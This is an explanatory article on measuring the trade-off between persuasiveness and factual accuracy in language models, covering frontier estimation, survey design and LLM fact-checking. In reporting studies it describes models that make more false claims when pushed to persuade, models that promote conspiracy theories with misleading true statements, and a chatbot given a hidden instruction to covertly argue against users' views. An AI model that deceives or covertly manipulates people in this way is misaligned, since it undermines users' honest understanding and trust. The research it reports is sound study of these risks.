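# Estimating the Trade-off Between Persuasiveness and Accuracy in Language Models

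## What a persuasion–accuracy frontier is

A persuasion–accuracy frontier is the set of best available combinations of persuasiveness and accuracy in language models that argue a case. Persuasiveness is how far a model moves people's opinions, and accuracy is how much of what it tells them is true. Researchers estimate the frontier to find out whether a model that persuades better must also be less accurate. The question became prominent in 2025, when Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

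A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer the text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The same model can argue in different ways depending on its prompt, the written instruction it gets before the conversation starts. The instruction may be simply to persuade, or to persuade by presenting many facts and much evidence. The second kind is called an information prompt. Post-training, which is any further training after a model has learned from the bulk of its text, also affects how it argues. Most post-training is meant to make models useful in conversation, but researchers can also use it to make them more persuasive. They might train the model on conversations that changed many minds, or have it write a dozen replies and send the one that a second model predicts will be most persuasive.

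A condition is one tested combination of model, prompt and training method. Each condition c gets two scores. Its persuasion effect, P(c), is the difference in average opinion after the conversation, in points on a 0–100 scale, between people who talked to the persuading model and a control group. Its claim accuracy, A(c), measures how true the model's checkable claims are, either as a mean score from 0 to 100 or as the share of claims that a fact-checker rates above some cutoff. On a plot with persuasion on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, each condition is a point, and the best conditions are toward the upper right, where both scores are high.

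### Domination

Condition c dominates condition d when

P(c) ≥ P(d) and A(c) ≥ A(d), and at least one of the two inequalities is strict.

Someone who cares only about these two scores then has no reason to use d. The Pareto frontier of a set of conditions, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of conditions that no other condition dominates. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) applies the same definition to the accuracy and efficiency of models, and includes a short proof that any finite set has exactly one frontier. Domination can't be circular, so in a finite set a chain of ever better conditions must end at one that nothing dominates. The frontier is unique because each condition is either dominated or not.

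Five invented conditions show how the sorting works.

| Condition | Model and method | Persuasion P | Accuracy A | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Small model, plain prompt | 5 | 78 | No: X and Y dominate it |
| W | Small model, information prompt | 8 | 70 | No: Y dominates it |
| X | Large model, plain prompt | 7 | 92 | Yes |
| Y | Large model, information prompt | 11 | 80 | Yes |
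| Z | Large model, information prompt, persuasion post-training | 13 | 66 | Yes |

Z is the least accurate of the five, but it stays on the frontier because none of the others moves opinion by 13 points. The frontier shows how much accuracy is lost for each point of persuasion gained in moving between X, Y and Z, but not which of them is best. Moving from X to Y gains 4 points of persuasion and loses 12 points of accuracy, or three points of accuracy for each point of persuasion. Moving from Y to Z loses seven points of accuracy for each point of persuasion.

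Accuracy also falls as persuasiveness rises across X, Y and Z. If one condition on the frontier were more persuasive than another and no less accurate, it would dominate the other, which would then not be on the frontier. Any frontier with at least two distinct points therefore slopes downward by construction, even if the scores are pure noise.

### Three claims about a trade-off

People who say that persuasion and accuracy trade off may mean any of three things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

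They may mean that the two scores correlate negatively across the tested conditions, as they do in the table, where the correlation is about −0.5. But the correlation depends on which conditions were tested. Adding a dozen weak models that score badly on both counts would make it positive without changing the scores of X, Y and Z. Real data can also show a positive correlation. Among the open models to which Hackenburg and colleagues gave identical chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

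Or they may mean that a particular intervention raises persuasion and lowers accuracy. In the table, the information prompt raises the small model's persuasion by 3 points and lowers its accuracy by 8. For the large model, the figures are 4 and 12. An experiment that randomly assigns people to prompts can firmly establish such an effect. But the effect is specific to one change in given models, and other changes may more than offset it. A developer who moves from V to Y adds the information prompt and switches to a better model at the same time, which raises persuasion by 6 points and accuracy by 2.

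The most demanding claim is that no achievable condition does better on both scores than the best ones now known. Only this claim concerns the true frontier, the best combinations that any model, prompt or training method could reach, including methods that nobody has tried. It helps to write it as a function:

M(a) = the greatest persuasion P(c) among achievable conditions with accuracy A(c) ≥ a.

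Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) set their training problem in this form in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They sought the largest shift in a listener's belief that kept an alignment score at or above a minimum. The score falls when the persuader uses tactics such as fabrication or coercion.

M(a) can never rise as the accuracy requirement a gets stricter, because a stricter requirement only removes things the persuader may say. It might fall steeply, slightly or not at all. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, give a reason to expect a small loss, at least when the position is true: a true claim has more and better evidence behind it, so its advocate may have little need to make things up. If M stayed level up to perfect accuracy, one condition could be both the most persuasive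 and the most accurate, and there would be no trade-off to estimate.

How long a trade-off would last depends on its cause. In *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the 2025 experiment, the UK AI Security Institute suggests that models that pack more and more facts into a conversation eventually run out of reliable ones and use weaker material. The institute offers this as one possible explanation, which it has not yet tested. If it is right, a better-informed model could use more facts before its accuracy fell. The trade-off would be harder to train away if listeners preferred false claims to true ones, but the institute says its findings do not imply such a preference.

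### Why tested conditions give only an inner bound

No study can try every achievable condition. Researchers test a finite list and compute the estimated frontier, which consists of the tested conditions that no other tested condition dominates on the measured values. Let m(a) be the greatest persuasion among the tested conditions with accuracy of at least a. Every tested condition is achievable, so m(a) is a maximum over part of the set that M(a) covers, and

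m(a) ≤ M(a) for every a.

The estimated frontier therefore lies on or inside the true one if it is drawn from the conditions' real scores. Measured scores contain error, which can place a condition outside the true frontier by chance. The size of the gap between the two frontiers cannot be determined from the tested points.

Suppose someone tests a sixth condition, a large model with a new kind of post-training, and finds a persuasion effect of 14 and an accuracy of 93. It dominates the other five. The frontier that ran from X through Y to Z shrinks to a single point, and the correlation across the six conditions is close to zero. The information prompt still lowers the old large model's accuracy by 12 points. The earlier experiment measured that effect correctly, but the sixth condition shows that the effect did not mark a limit on how accurate a persuasive model can be.

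A single better point is thus enough to refute a proposed frontier. However many worse points have been tested, proving the frontier still requires an argument that covers the untested conditions, such as a demonstration that true claims alone cannot move people further. The trivial exception is a condition with perfect accuracy that brings every listener to the top of the opinion scale, since no other condition could do better on either measure.

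Estimated frontiers can move. Wei and colleagues combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few clean demonstrations and a penalty for misaligned tactics, and got better trade-offs than with any one of these measures alone, though they used a simulated listener. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested human listeners, giving the information prompt from the 2025 experiment to a newer model, GPT-5.6. People's opinions moved by 12.6 points, and the 2025 fact-checking procedure rated about 96 percent of the model's claims as accurate. With the same prompt, GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiment, had reached only 62 percent. This is strong evidence that the loss of accuracy seen in 2025 was not inevitable. It is not conclusive, because the study measured opinions before and after the persuasive conversation without a comparison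 group that skipped it, and because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 issues on which persuasion had already worked well.

Economists face the same difficulty when they estimate the most a firm could produce from given inputs. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (Daouia, Florens and Simar, 2010) analyses an estimator called the free disposal hull, the lowest staircase that covers all the observed firms. If we treat inaccuracy as the input and persuasion as the output, m(a) is that staircase. Without measurement error, the staircase never rises above the true frontier and approaches it as the sample grows, though this can be slow. With one input and a high density of firms right up to the frontier, halving the typical gap takes four times as many firms. If the density instead falls linearly to zero at the frontier, it takes eight times as many.

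Even this slow convergence requires the firms to be random draws from a population that extends all the way to the frontier. *Assignment at the Frontier* (2025) makes the condition explicit, requiring that zero inefficiency be possible at given inputs, and warns that observations near the frontier may be scarce. Persuasion research cannot make this assumption, because researchers choose their conditions from the models and methods available in a given year, not at random from everything achievable, and nobody knows whether any of those conditions comes close to the limit. Testing more prompts on the models of 2025 would have filled in the staircase for 2025 but revealed little about GPT-5.6.

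### Audience, topics and measures

P(c) and A(c) are measured in conversations with particular people about particular topics, so a frontier for one audience need not hold for another. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed this with a single chatbot by telling some participants beforehand that it would try to persuade them, and how. These participants' opinions moved by 6.3 points from before the conversation to after it, half as much as those of participants who got no warning, while the accuracy of the chatbot's claims hardly differed (95 against 96 percent). The same model and prompt therefore gave two points far apart on the plot, depending on whether the audience had been warned.

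Topics matter at least as much, and so does the side the model takes. Costello and colleagues instructed a model to use only accurate arguments. When it promoted conspiracy theories, the instruction cut its persuasive effect, measured from before to after the conversation, by about two-thirds. When it argued against them, they detected no loss. Plotted separately, the trade-off would be steep for promoting conspiracy theories and almost absent for debunking them, so an average over both would not describe either case accurately.

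Which of two persuaders dominates the other can also depend on how the researcher summarises the same accuracy ratings. Suppose half of persuader A's claims score 100 for truth and the other half score 40, while all of persuader B's claims score 60. A is more accurate by mean score, at 70 against 60, but B is more accurate by the share of claims scoring above 50, at 100 percent against 50 percent.

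The opening question is ambiguous in a similar way, because "more that is false" can mean a larger share of false claims or a larger number of them. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaders made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers held them to human message length and writing speed. If 90 percent of the claims were accurate in both cases, the listener would still hear nearly four false claims in the longer conversation and about one in the shorter.

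Neither count detects misleading use of true statements, such as leaving out context or placing facts together so that they suggest a false conclusion. Costello and colleagues found signs of this. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, chatbots that promoted a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points from before the conversation to after, depending on the study. These conversations score near the top for claim accuracy, although fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

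## How surveys measure persuasion

Researchers measure a condition's persuasion effect in an experiment where people state their opinion, talk to a chatbot and then state their opinion again. Several later studies use the procedure of the 2025 UK experiment or a close variant.

### The procedure

In that experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first passed a short writing test, read a consent form saying that they might talk to an AI model, and gave basic facts about themselves. Each participant then received a randomly chosen political issue and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with three statements about it. Using three statements made the opinion score depend less on the wording of any one. Participants also explained their opinion in their own words.

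The study then randomly assigned participants either to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation, or to a conversation with a persuading model. The model and its prompt, one of eight, were also chosen at random. A conversation ran for 2 to 10 turns, where a turn is a message from the participant and the model's reply. Participants could leave after the second turn and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the same three statements again.

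To estimate the effect, researchers fit a regression, a formula that predicts the later opinion from the earlier one and from the group a person was in:

Yᵢ = α + τTᵢ + βXᵢ + εᵢ

Yᵢ is participant i's opinion after the conversation, and Xᵢ is their opinion before it. Tᵢ is 1 if the participant talked to the persuading model and 0 if they were in the control group. The constant α and the slope β describe how earlier opinions predict later ones when nobody tries to persuade, and εᵢ is the variation the formula doesn't explain. The coefficient τ is the persuasion effect, the difference in later opinion between treated and untreated people who had the same initial opinion. When there are many conditions, each has its own T, and P(c) is the coefficient on the T for condition c.

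Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a plain comparison of later opinions would also be right on average. It would be much noisier, though, because most of the variation in later opinions has nothing to do with the chatbot. People who opposed a policy before the conversation mostly still oppose it afterwards. If opinions have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between earlier and later answers is ρ, adjusting for earlier opinions cuts the unexplained standard deviation from σ to σ√(1 − ρ²). For example, if σ is 25 points and ρ is 0.8, the unexplained standard deviation falls to 15 points. With 500 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the effect then falls from 3.1 points to 1.9. A study without the adjustment would need 2.8 times as many people to get the same margin of error.

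The adjustment also corrects for chance differences between the groups. If the treated group happens to start 2 points higher, a comparison without the adjustment would add about 1.6 points to the chatbot's estimated effect. Subtracting each person's earlier answer from the later one is a cruder correction, equivalent to fixing β at 1. It works nearly as well when the two answers are strongly correlated, but it adds more noise than it removes when their correlation is below 0.5.

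The analysis must also account for people who take part more than once. The 76,977 participants in the 2025 experiment were 42,357 different people, some of whom took part in more than one of its three studies. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, many participants held several conversations and each human persuader talked to many people, so Hackenburg and colleagues gave every participant and every persuader a separate baseline in the regression. Without these baselines, the regression would treat ten conversations with one stubborn person as evidence from ten people, and the margins of error would be too small.

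Other experiments use other scales. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, collected twelve comparisons of AI and human persuaders. Nine used a five-point scale, two used a 101-point scale, and one measured the share of people who complied. In two of the twelve, participants only judged how effective a message was. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such judgments may overstate how much the message persuades.

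Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, asked one five-point question after the conversation and, for their main results, counted only whether the answer expressed support. This measure counts a shift from neutral to mild support but not one from strong to mild opposition. Effects measured this way can look much larger than the average shift along the scale. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported the effect of a single conversation both ways. It moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12 percent of the scale's length, but raised support for a specific policy, coded as yes or no, by 21 percentage points.

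The choice of measure might also change which prompt appears more persuasive. Chen and colleagues, who used a yes-or-no measure, reused the information prompt from the 2025 experiment word for word and found no overall advantage over a plain prompt. With GPT-4.1, the information prompt raised support by 13 percentage points, compared with 17 for the plain prompt. But their models and issues also differed from those of 2025, so the measure may not explain the result.

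### Control groups and before-to-after changes

The change between a participant's first and second ratings includes everything that moved their answer, not only the conversation. Some participants reconsider after writing down their reasons, and others answer a little differently the second time. This drift is a particular problem when the chatbot argues against whatever view the participant holds, as it did for Velez and colleagues. Among people who rate themselves as opposed to a policy, some gave an unusually low rating by chance, and their next rating will tend to be higher even if the chatbot has no effect. A control group drifts in the same way, so comparing the treated group with it isolates the effect of the conversation.

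Studies differ in what the control group does. Chen and colleagues' control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page. In the comparison with human experts, the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. This is called an active control, and it also removes any effect of chatting itself on people's answers.

A control group matters less for ranking conditions than for measuring their effects. Suppose drift adds δ points to every condition in an experiment. The before-to-after changes for conditions c and d are then P(c) + δ and P(d) + δ, and δ cancels when we subtract one from the other. Hackenburg and colleagues left out the control group in 2025 when they compared training methods. An experiment without a control group can therefore still show which of its conditions dominate which, provided that participants were randomly assigned to them. But all its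 points are δ too far to the right on the plot, so we can't safely compare them with points from an experiment that had a control group.

### Ceilings, dropout and paid participants

On a scale that ends at 100, someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points. If half of an audience starts at 40 and the other half at 90, a persuader who could otherwise move anyone by 15 points records an average gain of 12.5, and one who could move anyone by 25 records 17.5. The measured gap between them is 5 points instead of 10, so any accuracy given up for the extra persuasion looks twice as large per point gained.

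People who start out opposed move further. For the most persuasive combination of methods in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 26.5 points among participants who initially disagreed, compared with 15.9 points overall. In the 2026 comparison, AI beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and by 3.7 points at the 75th. This is probably partly a ceiling effect, because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale, but they may also have heard most of the arguments. To limit the ceiling effect, the 2025 researchers picked their first ten issues from those with moderate public support.

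Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of the experiment, but dropout can make them less comparable by the end. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment in the 2025 experiment, and between 3.5 and 5.0 percent in the comparison with experts. The rate differed somewhat between conditions in both. If 3 percent of a group leave, and their opinions would have been 20 points lower than those of the people who stayed, the group's average comes out 0.6 points too high. An error of that size hardly matters for an effect of 10 points, but it could matter for small differences between conditions, such as the average gain of 0.63 points from reward-model selection in commercial models in 2025.

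In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues checked in two ways whether dropout had biased their results. They repeated their analysis on the assumption that everyone who left had kept their earlier opinion, and the main results held. For the comparison with experts, they computed Lee bounds. This method removes participants from the group with less dropout until the rates match, once by removing those with the highest scores and once by removing those with the lowest, to give a worst and a best case. AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders even in the worst case.

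Paid online participants differ from the public in some ways, and they have a reason to read what a chatbot writes. Hackenburg and colleagues found much the same results after weighting their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education. They also cite earlier research in which effects among online workers correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. That correlation is better evidence for the ranking of conditions than for the size of any one effect, because it can be high even if online workers' opinions always shift twice as much as those of the public.

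Results from Velez and colleagues suggest that the sizes may differ. In a trial on Prolific, one conversation about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another. Among registered voters recruited by email, a similar conversation moved it by 0.36. The comparison is loose because the voters had already been using the researchers' chatbot for three months. They were also far from a random sample of voters, since only 4,423 of the 4.97 million people invited had enrolled.

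Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear, since they answer the same question twice and can easily guess the purpose of what comes in between. When Velez and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had been trying to persuade, participants rated the openly persuasive one 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one. But the wish to please researchers is a weaker explanation when acting on it costs participants money. In one experiment of the 2026 comparison, participants who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children than those who had had a neutral chat. The wish to please also doesn't explain why participants in another study changed their answers only half as much when a warning had made the chatbot's aim plain.

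Hackenburg and colleagues add that some of the effect remained months later, when a wish to please should no longer affect answers. This argument applies only to the part that lasted. The larger part, which faded, could have been real persuasion that wore off, politeness, or a mixture. The wish to please matters for the frontier only if it differs between conditions, because an equal amount in each cancels out, as drift does. A prompt that makes the desired answer more obvious will look more persuasive than it is.

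### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again after a month. Among returning participants who had talked to GPT-4o, 36 or 42 percent of the immediate effect remained, depending on which of two sets of conversations they had been in.

The 2026 comparison had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated their opinions again after 5 to 10 months. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which counts against the idea that a rapid stream of claims impresses people only briefly. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months,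 when participants received a new bonus to share.

If every condition keeps the same fraction of its effect, fading shrinks the plot horizontally without changing the order of the points, but it raises the amount of accuracy lost per point of persuasion. In the previous section's invented example, accuracy fell by 7 points for each point of persuasion gained between condition Y and condition Z. If only 14 percent of each effect lasts, accuracy falls by 50 points for each lasting point of persuasion. Y and Z also become much harder to tell apart, because measurement error doesn't shrink along with the effects.

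The order would change if some kinds of persuasion faded faster than others. For example, a false claim might have less effect after a listener came across a correction. These follow-ups do not show whether that happens, because the one-month percentages average all eight prompts, and every AI persuader in the later study's opinion experiments used the information prompt.

### Opinions and actions

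Campaigns usually want people to act, and a change of opinion may not lead to action. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured both opinions and actions. Models talked to participants about causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the welfare of pigs, and tried to get them to sign a real petition. To sign, participants had to enter a name and an email address, which went to the petition's website. The share who signed was higher than among people who had chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

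The conditions that moved opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight prompts in the second. With so few data points, the approximate 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. A moderate positive relation could still exist, especially since noise in the measured effects pulls such correlations towards zero.

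Comparing the prompts is more informative, because participants were randomly assigned to them. The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of the eight at getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them raised it by 23.7 points, and one that led people step by step from shared values to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. All eight prompts increased signing, and their effects differed by at most 7.5 points, whereas the largest effect on support for the petition was more than ten times the smallest.

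Participants' reports suggest a reason. Opinions changed more in conditions where people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but signing did not rise (−0.15). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from existing supporters, who presumably needed prompting more than facts. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters had been too near the top of the opinion scale to move, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

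The two measures agree better on larger contrasts. In the comparison with experts, AI beat professional fundraisers both at changing opinions and at raising money, gaining 21 pence per person to their 7. But Hackenburg and colleagues used a different prompt for the fundraising task, one about what a donation achieves, so the usual information prompt might not have done as well.

The frontier could look quite different if the horizontal axis showed signing instead of opinion. The table includes conditions X, Y and Z from the earlier example and a fourth, U, whose prompt asks for commitments. The numbers are invented, but the gap in signing between U and Y is close to the measured gap between the pledge prompt and the information prompt.

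| Condition | Model and method | Accuracy | Effect on opinion | Effect on signing | On the opinion frontier? | On the signing frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Large model, commitment prompt | 90 | 6 | 21 | No: X dominates it | Yes |
| X | Large model, plain prompt | 92 | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Large model, information prompt | 80 | 11 | 16 | Yes | No: U and X dominate it |
| Z | Large model, information prompt, persuasion post-training | 66 | 13 | 17 | Yes | No: U and X dominate it |

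Moving from X to Z gains 6 points on opinions but lowers accuracy by 26 points. Z is also less effective than X at getting people to sign, so someone who wants signatures has no reason to accept the lower accuracy. The remaining trade-off, between X and U, is 2 points of accuracy for 2 points of signing. In real data, the trade-off could instead be steeper for actions than for opinions, for example if exaggerating a petition's chance of success won many signatures.

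### Conversations outside a survey

A survey guarantees that the persuasive conversation takes place, so Velez and colleagues tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a hidden instruction told one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income as part of a survey. The rest of the participants, including those in the first group, had a neutral one.

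The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert persuasion, where the confidence interval just touches zero. The conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, and covert persuasion changed it by 1 point. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect built up over time. About 81 percent of each group answered the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the difference.

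Part of the reason is that people rarely saw the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations in the covert group, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to steer users towards economic topics. But when Velez and colleagues scaled up the estimate to cover only people whom the covert instruction had exposed to an argument, it was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

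The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Most people had encountered the covert arguments days or weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation came immediately before the questions. Among participants with a suitable opening in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, though this group is not a random subset. The tenfold gap therefore combines the effects of rare exposure, weak arguments and fading, so it does not measure how much less persuasive a survey conversation would be in ordinary life.

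A side experiment supports the idea that getting people to discuss the topic matters. When the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The effect of a condition c on a whole population of users is roughly q(c) × P(c), where q(c) is the share of users who have a persuasive conversation and P(c) is its average effect on them. If q is the same for every condition, low exposure shrinks all the effects by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But q may differ between conditions. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot found it more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, although they used it about as much as others during the study. Suppose the information prompt has an effect of 11 points but deters people, so that only 2 percent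 of users have the conversation, while a plain prompt has an effect of 7 points and reaches 4 percent. Across all users, the plain prompt moves average opinion by 0.28 points and the information prompt by 0.22.

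## How human and LLM fact-checkers measure accuracy

Participants can report their own opinions, but someone else has to judge whether what they heard was true. Professional fact-checkers can check a few hundred messages. The persuaders in the 2025 UK experiment wrote 668,823 messages, so Hackenburg and colleagues used large language models (LLMs) for nearly all of the checking, and later studies have done the same. A condition's measured accuracy therefore depends on how well one language model can judge another's claims.

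### From conversation to score

The checking had two steps. First, GPT-4o read each message and listed every checkable claim, leaving out common knowledge. It was instructed to rewrite each claim so that it made sense alone, keeping the country, the period and any source the persuader had cited, and replacing phrases such as "the proposal" with the proposal's name. This step produced 466,769 claims, fewer than one per message, so at least three in ten messages contained none.

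A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), cited its sources and gave a short explanation. It rated each claim separately, so it could not detect true claims arranged to mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the share of claims in each conversation that scored above 50, then averaged these shares to get the accuracy of a model or prompt. Across the whole experiment, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, and the mean score was 77.

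Costello and colleagues made different choices at each step. They used GPT-5-mini to extract claims and then to discard vague generalities, value judgements and truisms. They kept only claims about the conspiracy theory under discussion, which left 12 or 13 of the roughly 35 claims in an average conversation, and scored a persuader on those that supported its assigned side. Sonar Pro, a Perplexity model that searches the live web, scored the claims. They called a claim false if it scored below 40, so a claim scoring 45 is inaccurate by the 2025 standard but not false by theirs. Claim densities from the two studies are not comparable either, because the same conversation could yield 35 claims or 12, depending on the filter.

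### What the validation supports

To test their procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to check 198 of the persuader's messages. For each message, the professionals counted the checkable claims and scored the accuracy of every claim, and of the message as a whole, from 0 to 100. The average of their answers correlated with the LLM's answers at 0.87 for the number of claims (95 percent confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90) and 0.84 for accuracy (0.79 to 0.88). The supplement also gives the correlations for each professional separately.

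| Comparison | Number of claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker A with the LLM | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fact-checker B with the LLM | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Average of A and B with the LLM | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Fact-checker A with fact-checker B | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The LLM agreed with each professional fact-checker about accuracy at least as closely as the two professionals agreed with each other. By this test, it could replace either professional without lowering agreement.

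Disagreement between the professionals also lowers their correlation with the LLM. If two raters correlate at 0.67 and their errors are independent, their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.67 / (1 + 0.67), or 0.80. The LLM's correlation with an error-free benchmark would then be 0.84/√0.80, or 0.94. But the errors may not be independent, because the LLM and the professionals could all make the same error by relying on the same mistaken web page.

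The choice of messages had the opposite effect and raised the correlation. Hackenburg and colleagues picked messages whose claim counts were evenly spaced from 0 to 10 and whose average accuracy was evenly spaced from 0 to 100. They had a good reason to do this, because a random sample would have contained mostly accurate messages and revealed little about how the LLM handles false claims. But a wider spread of scores gives a higher correlation even when the errors are just as large. Suppose that the LLM's scores for ordinary messages have a standard deviation k times that of the selected sample. With the same errors, a correlation of r in the selected sample corresponds in ordinary messages to

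r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. If the standard deviation in ordinary messages were 15, k would be 0.52, and the correlation of 0.84 would fall to 0.63.

The validation also compared average scores for whole messages, but the share of accurate claims depends on whether each claim scores above or below 50. Errors on individual claims can cancel out in an average, so a correlation between averages doesn't measure how often the LLM rejects a true claim or accepts a false one.

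The main weakness for estimating the frontier is that all 198 messages came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the validation cannot show whether the LLM is equally accurate on other models' claims. Adding messages from a second model would not have solved this if the researchers had still reported only a correlation, because a checker that scores every claim 20 points too low still correlates perfectly with the truth. Suppose each model supplied half of the sample and the LLM scored one model's messages 10 points too low relative to the other's. If the other errors stayed the same, the correlation would drop only from 0.84 to 0.83, well within the confidence interval.

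The validation is therefore good evidence that the LLM can distinguish one model's very accurate messages from its very inaccurate ones, but weak evidence that a 10-point difference between two models or two prompts is real.

### Errors that differ between conditions

Two rates describe how a checker errs when it sorts claims into accurate and inaccurate. Its sensitivity is the share of true claims that it rates as accurate, and its specificity is the share of false claims that it rates as inaccurate. Let p be the true share of accurate claims. The checker will then report

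measured share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses this relation for LLMs that grade the output of other models.

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in two conditions, the measured gap in accuracy is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.8, that factor is 0.75, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 15 points. Equal error rates therefore make a real loss of accuracy look smaller but cannot create a false one.

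Checker error that differs between conditions can create an apparent difference in accuracy where none exists. Suppose that 90 percent of claims are true in each of two conditions, and that the checker correctly rejects 80 percent of false claims in both. In one condition, the persuader uses familiar facts, and the checker recognises 95 percent of the true claims. In the other, the persuader uses obscure facts, and the checker recognises only 80 percent.

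- Familiar claims: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 87.5 percent
- Obscure claims: 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent

The measured gap is 13.5 points, although the two persuaders are equally accurate. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues measured a gap of 12.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o.

Obscure claims are a particular concern because models given the information prompt were instructed to focus on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and to cite specific studies. A checker may fail to find a figure from a little-known report even if the persuader quoted it correctly. The 2025 checker's instructions provided only a scale from 0 to 100, with no way to mark a claim as unverifiable, and a score of exactly 50 counted as inaccurate. The checker may therefore have simply found no evidence for some of the claims counted as inaccurate.

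Differential error can also hide a real loss of accuracy. If only 70 percent of the obscure claims were true, and the checker accepted 95 percent of those but also 60 percent of the false ones because it found nothing against them, the measured share would be 84.5 percent, and a true gap of 20 points would appear as a gap of 3.

Some evidence from outside persuasion research suggests that LLM fact-checkers do better on some claims than on others. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that they were weak on factual statements and in underrepresented languages, and suggested that tests on English political claims may overstate their reliability. In *CANDY* (2025), a test with Chinese claims, an LLM working alone correctly judged 78 percent of claims from before the end of GPT-4o's training data and 71 percent of more recent ones. Each group had 70 claims, so the difference could be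 due to chance.

Web search should help with recent and obscure claims, but it does not by itself make a checker reliable. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested how well 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek could predict the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Some of the models could search the web or reason at length. The study concluded that these abilities were not enough, and that the models needed relevant evidence already selected for them. Predicting PolitiFact's verdicts is harder than checking claims for a persuasion study, because PolitiFact also uses verdicts between true and false. A model can miss the exact verdict and still put the claim on the right side of 50. Today's models are also much stronger, but the accuracy scores from the UK experiment come from a 2025-generation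 checker.

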